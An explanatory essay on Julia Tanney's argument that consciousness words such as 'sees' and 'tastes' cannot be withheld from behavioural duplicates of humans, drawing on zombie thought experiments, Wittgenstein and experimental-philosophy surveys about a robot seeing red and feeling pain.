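# Whether the explanatory role of consciousness concepts rules out withholding them from behavioural duplicates of humans

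## What is a behavioural duplicate, and what would it mean to withhold consciousness words from it?

A behavioural duplicate is a creature that behaves, and in any ordinary situation would behave, exactly as a given human being does, whatever it has inside. Philosophers of mind imagine such creatures to work out what must be true of a creature for everyday words like "sees", "tastes", "feels pain" and "is awake" to apply to it. Suppose a dinner guest named Hugo duplicates the behaviour of an ordinary man named Paul. Hugo tries the soup and says it has too much salt. He prefers the second wine to the first, and when someone asks why, he says the first is thin and a little sour, then tastes it again and takes back "sour". When the evening sun comes in at the window, he squints, complains of the glare and moves his chair. The other guests later learn that Hugo has nothing in his head that a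 neurologist would recognise as a brain.

Withholding consciousness words here means refusing to apply them to a creature that meets the standards by which people apply them to one another, such as refusing to say that it tasted salt. Julia Tanney (2004) argues in *On the Conceptual, Psychological, and Moral Status of Zombies* that this refusal would be unprincipled. She defends this by looking at how people ordinarily justify using these words and what they use them to explain.

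The natural worry is that Hugo might do everything he does while feeling nothing. He would then lack what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it. For example, the soup tastes a certain way to Paul, whatever he says about it. A "behavioural zombie" is a behavioural duplicate without phenomenal consciousness. Calling Hugo a zombie at the outset would stipulate that he has no experiences, so it is better to call him a duplicate, which leaves that question open.

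### Three degrees of likeness

Hugo resembles Paul in behaviour and perhaps in nothing else. Such creatures pose a problem for logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds mean the same as statements about behaviour and dispositions to behave. On that view, "Paul has toothache" means that he holds his jaw, avoids cold drinks, would say yes if asked, and so on. If a creature could meet all these conditions and feel nothing, logical behaviourism is false. Flanagan and Polger (1995), in *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness*, describe critics who argue similarly against the Turing test, which compares a machine's responses with a person's. These critics say the test may detect intelligent behaviour but cannot detect consciousness.

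A functional duplicate matches Paul more closely than a behavioural duplicate does. Its inner states also have the same causal relations to inputs, outputs and one another as Paul's, though they may be made of different stuff. *Zombies on the web*, by Chalmers, gives the example of a system with silicon chips instead of neurons. In a stranger version, which goes back to Ned Block, a population of tiny people disable a brain and do its work themselves, each using a phone to send and receive the signals of one neuron. Philosophers use the idea of an unconscious functional duplicate to argue against functionalism, the theory that having a mind consists in having states with the right causal relations. The argument requires only that such a duplicate be logically possible, and Chalmers himself denies that one could actually exist.

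A physical duplicate matches Paul in every physical respect, "down to the tiniest neurophysiological details", as Kirk puts it in *Zapping the Zombies*. A physical duplicate without experience is a zombie in the strict sense. Philosophers use zombies to test physicalism, the view that the physical facts fix all the facts, including the mental ones. Hugo would not work as a test because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* explains, many physicalists accept that merely behavioural or functional duplicates might lack experience. For example, a physicalist who thinks that pain is a state of the nervous system can accept that a silicon creature feels none.

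The idea of a strict zombie came late to philosophy. Descartes thought that a machine built to pass for a human being could always be detected, because it could not use language creatively or act suitably in arbitrarily varied situations, so for him the question of a perfect duplicate did not arise. It arose in the nineteenth century, when T. H. Huxley and others concluded that physical causes account for all human behaviour and that consciousness is a by-product with no effects (epiphenomenalism). In 1931 G. F. Stout found it incredible that, on this view, people would still have built bridges, written books and spoken in Parliament if nobody had ever experienced anything. Keith Campbell described an "imitation man" in 1970, Robert Kirk introduced the name "zombies" in 1974, and David Chalmers made the most systematic use of them against physicalism in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Kirk now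 thinks the idea rests on a badly mistaken conception of consciousness, and *Zapping the Zombies* is an attack on it. Tanney identifies an assumption common to these discussions, that having "conscious experiences" is necessary for being conscious at all.

Her own case concerns behavioural duplicates, but if it is sound it also covers functional and physical duplicates, which are closer to Paul and meet every behavioural standard that Hugo meets. Anyone who accepts that Hugo's behaviour is enough for "he tastes the salt" cannot withhold the same words from a creature with that behaviour and Paul's neurons as well, unless having neurons counts against it. Robb (2014), reviewing Tanney's book *Rules, Reason, and Self-Knowledge*, reads her argument as extending in this way. The step assumes that a physical duplicate would behave like Paul. Descartes would have denied this, since he thought that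 a human body without its immaterial mind might go on breathing and digesting but could not behave in characteristically human ways. His objection does not apply to the modern zombie, because its inventors stipulate that physical causes suffice for every movement it makes.

The reverse inference, from physical duplicates to behavioural ones, does not work. Kirk argues that experiences cannot be non-physical extras without effects, because nobody could then attend to them or compare them. Even if he is right and every physical duplicate of Paul is conscious, that would not show whether Hugo is conscious, because Hugo is different inside. Tanney's task is therefore harder than Kirk's. As Robb notes, philosophers normally regard behavioural zombies as the least controversial kind of zombie.

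### What counts as behaving the same

A behavioural duplicate has to match a human in how it would behave, so behaving the same way through one dinner is not enough. Harnad (1995), in *Why and How We Are Not Zombies*, sets the period at a lifetime. The match also has to cover situations that never arise. If Hugo is a duplicate of Paul, who pushes oysters to the side of his plate, then Hugo would have done the same if somebody had served oysters at this dinner, even though nobody did.

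A duplicate also needs a body and senses, because people recognise, handle and react to things as well as talk about them. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, imagines a pen-pal who encloses a blue object with a letter and asks for an opinion of it. A computer that handled only symbols could not answer. The duplicate has to match humans only as far as another person could notice. Harnad (1991), in *A Machine Incarnation of an Old Philosophical Problem*, requires a candidate to do everything real people do in a way that is indistinguishable "to a person". A delay in Hugo's replies that only a laboratory clock could detect would not disqualify him.

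The boundary between behaviour and internal workings is not entirely clear. Harnad counts blushing, widening pupils and heart rate as arguably part of outward performance. He assigns the brain's electrical activity, bleeding and whatever a surgeon would find to a stricter level, at which a creature must match people internally too. On this division, surgery and brain scans fall outside Hugo's description, because they reveal what is inside him rather than what he does. Harnad adds that brain scans play no part in how people judge one another day to day. That is true, but it does not make the inside irrelevant, and he grants that some details of a creature's construction must be essential to its having a mind, though he thinks nobody can find out which.

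Bleeding is hard to exclude from what Hugo must duplicate. If a bread knife slips, the other guests will see whether he bleeds, and kitchen accidents are ordinary situations. Anaesthetics and other drugs raise the same difficulty. Visits to the dentist are ordinary too, and so is drinking wine, which makes Paul talk louder and repeat himself by the fourth glass. If Hugo stayed alert under gas, he would give himself away, just as he would if he never squinted. It is sensible to require the outward effect but not the mechanism. Hugo must go quiet when Paul would, but a sensor and a switch may bring this about in Hugo, where in Paul a chemical acts on nerve cells.

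Each such inclusion, however, limits how different the duplicate can be on the inside. Harnad observes that the more of a system's performance a model has to reproduce, the fewer ways there are to build the model. Suppose Hugo had to lose his speech after every blow, fever and drug that would silence Paul, and after no others. His inside would have to match Paul's in a great many ways, and perhaps only something very like a human brain would do. If "would behave" covered every possible intervention on the body, Tanney's thesis would be modest, because hardly any strange creatures would qualify. If it covers only a lifetime of ordinary situations, with no instruments and no opening up, Hugo may run on silicon, or even on Block's imaginary lookup table, a machine that finds each response in an enormous stored list. The narrower range of situations is the one to keep, because it makes the thesis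 bolder and fits Tanney's wording, which covers duplicates "however unlike us they are 'on the inside'".

Harnad uses a thought experiment to show how much behavioural duplicates can differ internally. You learn that nine close friends of forty years are all man-made. Three match people only in behaviour, three also match in how their nervous systems work but are made of synthetic materials, and three match down to the molecules. Harnad asks which of the nine could safely be stripped of their civil rights, and he expects the answer to be none. The story makes it seem arbitrary to withhold consciousness words from any of them, but it relies on the reader's sympathies and doesn't show whether those are a reliable guide to consciousness.

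There may also be few internal designs that can produce the behaviour. Harnad's hunch is that requiring the full range of human performance is enough to rule out every unconscious candidate. He takes some comfort from the fact that natural selection produced conscious creatures by selecting only on performance. But evolution worked with one stock of materials, so its results show that one conscious design works without settling whether every working design is conscious.

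### Possibility, knowledge and the use of words

Three questions about Hugo are easily confused: whether a creature could behave as he does without having experiences, whether anyone could know that Hugo was such a creature, and whether words like "tastes" apply to him.

Whether zombies could exist depends on the sense of "could". Flanagan and Polger give the example of the Pope and Mother Teresa having a picnic on the moon, which is absurdly unlikely but doesn't violate logic or the laws of nature. They hold that behavioural zombies appear to be possible in the same way. Chalmers makes the weaker claim that the idea of a physical zombie is consistent, even if none could exist in a world with our laws. Philosophers also disagree about whether being able to conceive of something coherently is any guide to whether it is possible.

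Harnad thinks that even if an unconscious Hugo is possible, nobody could find out that the actual Hugo is unconscious. A complete theory of how Hugo works would predict everything he does equally well with or without the assumption that he is conscious. Physicists, by contrast, had reason to accept quarks because their theory could not predict the data without them. Opening Hugo up would not help, because an unfamiliar interior is evidence against his being conscious only if one already knows which interiors matter. Flanagan and Polger consider a "Brainy-Turing-Test" that requires a matching nervous system as well as matching behaviour. They reject it as a detector of consciousness because a zombie with the right brain is still conceivable, and because a different organ might do the same job, as artificial hearts do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers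 treat this kind of scepticism as a reason to reject the zombie idea, while Campbell treated it as confirmation, on the ground that people really are ignorant of one another's minds.

Tanney's argument is about which words apply to Hugo. Someone could hold that Hugo's inner life is unknowable and still say that he saw the glare, as everyone says of Paul. Robb describes roughly this position on behalf of those who think zombies are possible, on which Hugo sees and is awake in the ordinary sense but lacks phenomenal consciousness, which each person grasps from the inside. (A concept grasped in that way is a phenomenal concept.) Whether the words apply to Hugo still bears on whether zombies are possible. If "tastes" is true of Hugo, and tasting in the ordinary sense includes felt experience, then a Hugo without experience is impossible. But Tanney can reach that conclusion only through a claim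 about what the ordinary words mean, which her opponents will dispute.

A guest who refuses to say that Hugo tasted the salt may mean that the statement is false, because Hugo registered the salt but nobody tasted it. Flanagan and Polger similarly attach a small "z" to "seeing" to name the zombie's unconscious counterpart of it. She then has to say what makes the statement false, and she can't point to anything in Hugo's behaviour. Or she may mean that nobody is entitled to make the statement, true or not, until they know more. She then has to explain why Paul's friends are entitled to say it of Paul on the same evidence. Harnad sees no non-arbitrary basis for crediting one with a mind and not the other if nobody could tell them apart over a lifetime. She could answer that Paul is built as she is and Hugo is not, but that is a reason to treat them differently only if build matters.

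She may also be changing the rule by proposing that, from now on, "tastes" applies only to creatures with a nervous system, or only to creatures with a normal history, which would exclude Swampman, the accidental replica of a man in Donald Davidson's thought experiment. Such a proposal is neither true nor false, but we can ask whether the revised word still serves the purpose of the old one. Tanney objects that the behavioural zombie forces this sort of change on people who believe they are using the words normally. If someone tells us that zombies act just as we do and yet cannot see, she writes in a passage that Robb quotes, "we should insist that we no longer understand what it means to see". The guest who calls the statement false will reply that the condition on what is inside Hugo was always part of the word's meaning, and much of the dispute depends on whether she is right.

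Tanney says that her argument relies on neither verificationism nor behaviourism. Verificationism is the view that a statement has meaning only if something could count as evidence for or against it. If that is right, and no evidence could bear on whether Hugo lacks experience, then "Hugo feels nothing" is meaningless, and so is the claim that he is a zombie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that presupposing verificationism against zombies begs the question, since people's ability to talk about their own experiences is itself a problem for verificationism. It makes much the same objection to behaviourism. Robb supports Tanney's claim about behaviourism, on the grounds that the logical behaviourists wanted to analyse mental concepts into dispositions, whereas she wants to chart how the concepts connect with one another and with everyday life. She starts from what people say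 when challenged to defend a remark like "he can taste the salt".

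## How does the argument from explanation go?

If a guest says that Hugo can taste the salt in the soup and her neighbour asks how she knows, she will probably answer that he put his spoon down after one mouthful, asked for water and noticed the difference when the cook brought out a milder batch. She won't mention his tongue or brain. She would defend the same claim about Paul in the same way. In the summary of her paper, Tanney describes her method as "assembling reminders" of how people ordinarily defend their use of mental concepts, which echoes Wittgenstein's account of what philosophers should do. Her reminders cover beliefs and desires as well as seeing and tasting. The paper became chapter 10 of *Rules, Reason, and Self-Knowledge* in 2013, alongside chapters criticising the idea that minds work by processing inner representations.

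### The argument in six steps

The numbered version below is a reconstruction based on Tanney's summary and Robb's account of the chapter. The division into steps is not Tanney's.

1. When someone challenges the remark that a person sees, tastes or is awake, speakers defend it by pointing to what the person does and can do in the circumstances.
2. A behavioural duplicate does and can do the same things in the same circumstances.
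3. Anyone who refuses to apply these words to the duplicate therefore needs a further ground, beyond those that settle the matter for people.
4. Every further ground adds a condition that the concept did not contain, so whoever relies on it has changed the concept.
5. The changed concept no longer explains what the old one explained.
6. So nobody has a good reason to withhold the old concept from the duplicate, or to adopt the new one in its place.

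Robb illustrates the opening steps with two everyday judgements. We would normally say that the duplicate sees, because he can pick out and describe the objects around him, and that he is awake, because he answers questions and reacts to requests. As Robb reads her, Tanney thinks that accepting a behavioural zombie requires "a radical break from our ordinary concept of consciousness", which is roughly step 4. She argues on both explanatory and moral grounds that nobody can legitimately withhold these words from creatures who behave as we do, and step 5 makes the explanatory grounds explicit.

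### Seeing the glare

When the evening sun came in, Hugo squinted and moved his chair, and a guest said Hugo saw the glare. Her neighbour suggested he only felt the heat on his face. She replied that he had complained about the light on the decanter before the sun reached his side of the table. He had also called the label on a bottle black, then turned the bottle away from the window and corrected himself to dark green. Nobody would ask for more evidence in Paul's case. If the neighbour still had doubts, he could move the bottle or hold a napkin in front of Hugo's eyes, and Hugo would succeed and fail exactly where Paul would.

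The neighbour then points out that Hugo has no visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. This is a further ground, because it played no part in settling whether Paul saw the glare. People spoke of seeing for thousands of years before anyone knew the visual cortex existed, and children still learn the word without hearing of it. If a surgeon announced that Paul had no visual cortex either, while Paul went on reading labels across the table, his friends would conclude that the surgeon had discovered something astonishing about how Paul sees, and would hardly conclude that he had been blind all along. So a rule that only creatures with a visual cortex can see looks like a new rule.

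"He moved his chair because he saw the glare" explains what Paul did, and it seems to explain what Hugo did too. Under the new rule the sentence is false of Hugo, so the guests need another way to explain why he moved. They might say that he "registered" the glare. But "registered" would then explain everything about Hugo that "saw" used to explain, and it would do the same for Paul, who also registered the glare and moved. The condition about the cortex would add nothing to the explanation of why either man moved his chair. It might help to explain why Paul's sight failed after a stroke. That is a question for a doctor about how Paul manages to see, and people can ask it only because they already know, without looking inside him, that he used to see and now does not.

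### Tasting the salt

Tasting is a harder case for Tanney, because someone who doubts that Hugo tastes his food is likely to care less about his tongue than about the flavour. Hugo says that the soup has too much salt. A salt meter could detect that too, but nobody says that a salt meter tastes soup, so the ordinary standards for tasting must require more than detecting salt. The guest who defends "he can taste it" will mention how Hugo compared the two wines and corrected himself about the first, and she may add that he liked the second less after eating the cheese. When Paul has a heavy cold, his friends say that he can't taste anything, and they defend this by saying that he can't tell the wines apart and has salted his potatoes twice. Hugo meets these standards whenever Paul does, and he would complain that everything tasted of cardboard whenever Paul would.

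The doubter's further reason is that the wine has no flavour for Hugo. No surgeon could find that absence, as one could find a missing cortex. If Paul says that the wine tastes sour to him, the guests accept this as settling how it tastes to him, unless he is joking or has misunderstood the word. Hugo says the same thing and is no more likely to be joking than Paul, yet the doubter accepts Paul's testimony and disregards Hugo's. In Tanney's terms, the doubter has begun to use "taste" in a new way, which allows that a man could compare, describe and enjoy wines for a lifetime without tasting any of them.

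It is less clear that the new concept of tasting has lost its power to explain. The doubter can say that the flavour made Paul complain about the soup, and that something else, which she may call registering, made Hugo complain. "Paul complained because he tasted the salt" would then be as good an explanation as before, and only Hugo's complaint would need a different one. Tanney can resist this if "because he tasted the salt" never worked by naming an inner cause. She holds that such explanations work by making a person's conduct intelligible in its setting. Without that view, step 5 would be much weaker for tasting than it was for seeing.

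### What each step rests on

Steps 1 and 4 are claims about usage. Step 1 describes what competent speakers do when challenged, so it could turn out to be false, and surveys of ordinary speakers bear on it. Step 4 is about which conditions the existing use of a word already includes. Step 2 only repeats the definition of a behavioural duplicate, so an opponent can't deny it without changing the example. Step 3 is a claim about justification, that a person who treats two cases differently must identify a relevant difference between them. Step 5 is about explanation, and the conclusion is about justification again.

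Claims about usage alone could not support the conclusion. People once justified calling a neighbour a witch by pointing to her muttering and to the cattle that had died after she passed. The women who met those standards were not witches, and witchcraft did not explain the dead cattle. An established way of applying a word gives speakers a reason to go on applying it only if the word helps them explain and predict things correctly. From "He saw the glare", the other guests can understand why Hugo moved and predict that he will be comfortable once someone has drawn the curtain. Step 5 therefore has a second role in the argument, because the explanatory success of the old concept also gives its ordinary standards their authority.

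An opponent is most likely to attack step 4. People defending a remark mention what is in doubt and leave out what everyone takes for granted. Nobody at the table doubts that Paul has a brain, so they wouldn't mention it even if having one had always been part of seeing. The story about the surgeon counts against this objection, since Paul's friends go on saying that he sees. But an opponent can answer that they would say so out of habit and that a more careful speaker would hesitate.

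The opponent can find a better model in medicine. Mosdell (2015), in another review of Tanney's book, describes Hilary Putnam's example of polio. Doctors first understood the disease through its effects and later discovered the virus that causes it. They can now say that a patient with all the symptoms but no virus does not have polio, and it would be odd to accuse them of changing the subject. If "sees" works like "polio", the neighbour who asks about Hugo's cortex may be pointing to what seeing was all along. Tanney replies, in Mosdell's summary, that not all explanatory concepts are alike. Words such as "pride" and "pain" explain by drawing together patterns in behaviour, and a reader can learn about pride from *Pride and Prejudice* without learning about any mechanism. Step 4 therefore isn't purely about usage, because whether a new condition changes the concept depends partly on what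 kind of explanation the concept gives.

Tanney states the result of step 4 most strongly on page 212 of the book, where she says that talk of zombies who cannot see would leave us no longer understanding what seeing is. As Robb quotes her, she extends this to all the other terms for consciousness that have "a perfectly normal role in our language". This is a stronger claim than that the refusal is unprincipled. A magistrate who fines one driver and lets another off for the same offence acts without principle, but everyone understands what he has done. The argument needs only the weaker claim, which is also easier to defend because philosophers who discuss zombies seem to understand one another well.

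The passage on page 212 also applies only to zombies defined as unable to see. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers describes his zombie twin as awake and able to report on his internal states and focus his attention, and denies only that any conscious experience accompanies this. The position Robb attributes to those who think zombies are possible starts from the same point.

### Is the argument behaviourist?

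Concluding from Hugo's behaviour that the ordinary words apply to him sounds like behaviourism. Robb declines to call Tanney a behaviourist, partly because she prefers mapping concepts to analysing them, and partly because she accepts that people have inner episodes of thought and deliberate, and that these sometimes cause what they do. But she questions how much they explain. In the chapter before the one on zombies, Tanney lists some mental acts that involve a particular inner occurrence, such as being struck by a thought, talking to oneself or having a mental image. But she thinks we can often rightly ascribe a belief to a person even if we assume that no particular process is going on inside. Paul may believe all evening that the last train leaves at eleven, although the thought crosses his mind only twice.

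This is enough to separate Tanney from the logical behaviourist, who translates statements about toothache into statements about dispositions to behave. If that translation is right, no one can have a toothache without the dispositions, or the complete set of dispositions without a toothache. Tanney's argument does not commit her to the first of these claims. She can still say that a man paralysed by a drug may be in agony.

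Tanney comes close to the second half, however, because the argument leaves no legitimate ground for withholding the words from a creature whose behaviour matches ours in all ordinary situations. She gives up the translation but keeps the consequence that behavioural zombies threaten. The objection that no list of behaviours could capture the meaning of "toothache" therefore doesn't affect her position. But a convincing example of a behavioural duplicate that felt nothing would count against her as well as the behaviourist, and she can't dismiss it just by pointing out that she has offered no analysis.

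### Does it depend on verificationism?

Tanney's argument is less direct than that of the verificationist, who quickly dismisses "Hugo feels nothing" as meaningless. In step 3, Tanney asks the guest who refuses to use the word for her reason, which is a fair request under any theory of meaning.

The argument could still end up relying on verificationism at step 4. Someone may propose that tasting always required an inner flavour that no one else could detect, and Tanney has to say why this was not part of the concept from the start. If she answered that nobody could check for it, she would be relying on verificationism. A better answer is that such a flavour plays no part in how people learn the word "taste", apply it, take it back or use it to explain one another's conduct. This answer ties a word's meaning to its use but still allows for truths that nobody can check. No one will ever find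 out whether a wolf drank from a certain stream exactly a thousand years ago, but the claim that one did makes sense because people know how to use "wolf" and "drank".

Her opponent will say that "Hugo feels nothing" also has a use, since people say of stones, and of patients under anaesthetic, that they feel nothing. Tanney has to reply that in those cases the words go with familiar standards. The patient, for example, does not flinch when the surgeon cuts and remembers nothing afterwards. Someone who says that Hugo feels nothing while he complains of a burnt tongue is using the words without those standards. This reply seems reasonable, but it is a substantial claim about meaning, and a philosopher who thinks that words can keep their sense without any of their usual standards will reject it. So the argument needs some view of how meaning depends on use, though it doesn't need verificationism.

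### Does it do without intuitions?

Discussions of zombies usually begin with the intuition that such creatures are possible. Tanney says that she does not rely on "intuitions" or on prior metaphysical commitments. A physicalist and a dualist could both accept the steps of her argument, since none of them is a claim about what minds are made of.

There are good reasons to want an argument that does not start from our intuitions about zombies. In *Zombie Intuitions*, Fischer and Sytsma (2021) consider how these intuitions may come from automatic inferences that readers of a zombie story draw from words with several related senses. The inferences remain active in the reader's mind even though the story's context defeats them. An intuition that arose this way would be evidence about how people process language, but very little evidence about what is possible.

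Frankish (2022) is suspicious of the word "zombie". Film zombies carry on many of the functions of life but seem to lack some animating essence, and to enjoy the film a viewer has to go along with a theory on which life involves such an essence. Frankish thinks philosophical zombies similarly encourage people to adopt a theory on which consciousness is an essence distinct from all functional processes, rather than bringing out what people already grasp about consciousness. If he is right, a reader who finds zombies compelling has already begun to accept a changed concept, which fits step 4 well.

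Step 1 concerns what people do every day, which anyone can check by listening, so it doesn't depend on intuitions about strange cases. The difficulty comes when Tanney applies the practice to Hugo, because it developed among human beings and animals, and nobody has ever met a creature like him. Tanney treats applying the words to Hugo as going on in the same way and refusing them as a revision. But the guest who refuses can claim that she is the one going on in the same way, since every creature she has ever described as tasting something had a brain. Both policies fit all the past cases, so choosing between them requires judging which similarities and differences between Hugo and Paul matter. That judgement is at least closely related to the intuitions that Tanney wants to avoid.

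She can again appeal to explanation to justify her choice. People have used these words to make sense of squinting, complaining and sending back the soup, and Hugo does all of these things. If that is what the words are for, it is natural to apply them to him too. An opponent who thinks people also use the words to refer to a feeling behind the squint will not find this decisive.

### Wittgenstein's forerunner

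The argument has an ancestor in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In section 281 an imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein's view amounts to saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein answers that one can say that something has sensations only of "a living human being and what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". Since he glosses "resembles" as "behaves like", Hugo seems to qualify even if a biologist would not count him as alive. Wittgenstein applies the same restriction to being blind, deaf and unconscious as to seeing, hearing and being conscious. A stone is not blind, because only the kind of thing that can see can be blind. Similarly, in everyday use an unconscious guest is one who has fainted or passed out, and Hugo, who is arguing at the table, has done neither.

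In section 282, the critic objects that pots in fairy tales can see and hear. Wittgenstein agrees, adds that such a pot can also talk, and asks whether we have a clear picture of when we would say that a pot talked. Children say that their dolls are in pain, but he calls this a secondary use of the concept. He asks the reader to imagine people who pitied only dolls, and it is hard to see what would make their attitude pity. He draws a comparison with a game of trains, which our children connect with what they know about trains. Children of a tribe without trains could learn the game from others, but one might say that it did not make the same sense to them as it does to us.

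In section 283, Wittgenstein considers the view that each of us learns what pain is from our own case and then transfers the idea to other things. He imagines having frightful pains and turning to stone while they last, and asks in what sense the stone would have the pains. In section 284, he looks at a stone and wonders how anyone could get the idea of ascribing a sensation to it. Then he looks at a wriggling fly, and the difficulty disappears, because pain now seems able to get "a foothold". The fly's movement makes the difference, and nobody has to examine its nerves first.

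The passage closest to modern zombies is section 420, where Wittgenstein asks whether he can imagine that the people around him are automata who lack consciousness but behave as usual. He can imagine it alone in his room, and he finds the idea a little uncanny. He then invites the reader to try it in the street, and to say of some children at play that their liveliness is mere automatism. He predicts that the words will either become meaningless or produce an uncanny feeling. *Human Beings and Automatons*, a paper on these remarks, treats seeing a person as an automaton as a limiting case. According to the paper, this is possible only because we do not normally see people that way, and no one can keep it up in daily dealings with them.

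These remarks fall short of Tanney's conclusion in two respects. First, Wittgenstein says that *only* what behaves like a human being can have pains ascribed to it. This makes human-like behaviour necessary for ascribing pain, but it doesn't follow that such behaviour is sufficient. Tanney needs the further claim that nobody can legitimately refuse to ascribe pain to a creature whose behaviour matches ours completely. Second, the remark about the street gives her some support, but it concerns what people can bring themselves to believe in company. A guest might be unable to think of Hugo as an automaton while he passes her the bread, and still suspect on the way home that he is one. Her inability to doubt him at the table would not show that her suspicion was mistaken.

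Tanney gives a reason, whereas Wittgenstein reports a difficulty. She asks what ground the guest on her way home has for treating Hugo differently from Paul, and whether the word the guest would be left with could still explain why he moved his chair. She asks the same question about creatures that philosophers invented after Wittgenstein's death to match us in every outward respect, including Swampman, who behaves normally but has an abnormal history. Giving a reason makes her argument depend on a factual claim about how people defend saying that someone sees or tastes, and a philosopher's recollection of her own habits may not be a reliable guide to everyone else's.

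## Do people apply these words by what a creature can do?

Tanney's first step is a claim about how people talk, so we can test it by asking them. Experimental philosophers, who use surveys and experiments to study philosophical questions, have done something close to this since 2008, when Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz published the first study of what the public thinks about consciousness. Most of this research is about whether ordinary people share philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, but the results also bear on what leads people to say that a creature sees something or feels pain.

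Researchers tend to ask separately whether a creature "sees", "smells" or "feels pain", rather than whether it is conscious, because in everyday talk "conscious" often just means awake. Children hardly use the word. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, found only one child using such a term in a large database of conversations, a nine-year-old reading a story in which a dog checks whether a sick rabbit is still conscious. Children in the same database said "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times. This fits Tanney's argument, which concerns common words.

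### Jimmy and the red box

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (2010), Sytsma and Machery asked people about either Jimmy, a simple robot that does not look human, or Timmy, an ordinary undergraduate. In one version of the story, Jimmy or Timmy had to pick out the red box from three boxes, one red, one blue and one green, and put it in front of the door, and he did. In the other, the red box gave him an electric shock and he did not try to move it again. Participants then answered "Did Jimmy see red?" or "Did Jimmy feel pain?", or the same question about Timmy, on a scale from 1 ("Clearly no") through 4 ("Not sure") to 7 ("Clearly yes").

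The researchers recruited participants through a website and dropped those who had misunderstood the story, including some who thought that "see red" meant "get angry". That left 231 people without philosophical training and 372 "philosophers", who had studied philosophy as graduates or as their main undergraduate subject. Their mean answers were:

| | Timmy saw red | Jimmy saw red | Timmy felt pain | Jimmy felt pain |
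|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-philosophers | 5.98 | 5.15 | 6.15 | 2.54 |
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 3.48 | 6.44 | 2.02 |

The non-philosophers' answers about seeing are what Tanney would expect. They knew that Jimmy was a machine, but on the whole they still said that he saw red, because he could pick out the red box. Unlike the neighbour at dinner, who treated Hugo's missing visual cortex as a reason to withhold the word, they did not treat Jimmy's lack of a brain as one. But his behaviour may not have been their only reason. In a later version of the story he has a video camera, which a reader might count as a kind of eye. To separate the two reasons, researchers would need a robot that sorts coloured boxes just as well with no visible means of doing so.

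The answers about pain are a problem for Tanney. Jimmy and Timmy both took a shock and avoided the box afterwards, yet people said that Timmy felt pain and that Jimmy did not. Sytsma and Machery stress that the two behave in the same way, so behaviour could not plausibly explain the different answers. If that is right, people require something other than behaviour before they say that a creature feels pain, and step 1 of the argument is false for "pain", one of Tanney's central words.

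But leaving a box alone after a shock is very little pain behaviour. A fuse that cuts the current does something similar. A person who burns his tongue on soup may gasp, reach for water, eat on the other side of his mouth for the rest of the evening and tell a friend the next day that it still hurts. Sorting three boxes is a fair part of what we expect of someone who can see colours, so Jimmy comes much closer to the ordinary standard for seeing than to the one for pain. We can't tell from the experiment whether participants denied him pain because he was a robot or because he did so little. A robot that also nursed its arm and asked someone to switch off the current would be a better test.

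The results so far support the argument for words like "sees" but not for "feels pain". This matters because someone who has doubts about Hugo usually cares most about pain. She may accept that he sees the label on the bottle and still think that nothing hurts him.

The philosophers leaned towards denying that Jimmy saw red. Tanney could say that they have learned a changed concept of seeing, which is roughly her diagnosis of the zombie literature. The philosophers could reply that they have noticed something about seeing that other people overlook. The scores don't show which explanation is right, but they do make it risky for a philosopher on either side to assume that everyone shares her reaction to Hugo.

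### What people think a robot lacks

Sytsma and Machery first explained the split by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant for the one who has it. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing red is usually neither. On this account, people think that a simple robot can perceive its surroundings but can't find anything pleasant or unpleasant.

They tested the idea with anger and smells. In their second study, non-philosophers tended to deny that Jimmy, the robot, felt anger (a mean of 3.06) and were neutral about whether he smelled banana (3.89). In the third, 177 people in a classroom answered questions about the smell of banana, vomit or isoamyl acetate, a chemical that smells of bananas but that most people have never heard of. For Timmy, the means were between 5.4 and 5.7. For Jimmy, they were 4.11 for banana and 4.15 for vomit, but 5.31 for isoamyl acetate. People were more willing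 to say that the robot smelled something when they did not know whether the smell was nice.

The answers about Jimmy and vomit were more scattered than an even spread over the seven points would be, so many participants must have been fairly definite and disagreed with one another. The mean near 4 therefore doesn't show that people were unsure. There may be no single public standard for applying a word like "smells" to a creature like Jimmy.

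Of the senses these studies cover, smell is the closest to taste. If the valence account were right, people might accept that a robot could taste salt but be less willing to say that it tasted a delicious wine. Tanney could accept that result, since Hugo shows likes and dislikes all evening, as when he chooses the second wine and sends back the soup. Someone who denies that Jimmy can smell pleasant things because nothing about him suggests that he enjoys anything is still judging by what he does.

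Sytsma later replaced the valence account with one that poses a greater problem for Tanney. *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind* suggests that ordinary people think of both colours and pains as qualities outside the mind. They think the red is on the box, where Jimmy can see it, and that a pain is in a hand or a tooth, but they doubt that there is any pain in a robot's arm for Jimmy to feel. If this is right, "feels pain" already includes a condition on the creature's body, and the guest who doubts that Hugo's tongue could contain a pain has not added anything to the concept.

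There is independent evidence that people think of pain in this way. Reuter and Sytsma asked participants about soldiers who are badly injured in battle but behave normally and deny feeling any pain until the fighting is over. Reuter reports that 70.2 per cent of participants said that such a soldier has pain during the battle but does not feel it, and the rest said that he has no pain. Most participants therefore attributed pain to the soldier because of his wound, even though he denied feeling any and showed no pain behaviour at the time. Other researchers have found that answers about pain depend heavily on context, and some think that the word "pain" has several meanings.

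Tanney could partly reply that people may apply "feels pain" according to behaviour and testimony, even if they apply "has a pain" according to the state of the body. Both answers that participants could choose from imply that the soldier does not *feel* pain during the battle, and participants seem to have accepted this because he acts normally and says he feels none. But people refused to say that Jimmy *felt* pain, so the reply works only if his behaviour was too limited to persuade them.

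### Did people mean that Jimmy saw?

Participants may have said that Jimmy saw red only to mean that he had somehow detected the colour. They would then have been using "see" in a purely informational sense, which leaves open whether they also have another sense for the felt experience. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, describes this as the most prominent response to the original experiment. It is usually raised against the claim that ordinary people lack a concept of phenomenal consciousness. It does not affect Step 1, because people apply the informational sense of "see" by what a creature can do.

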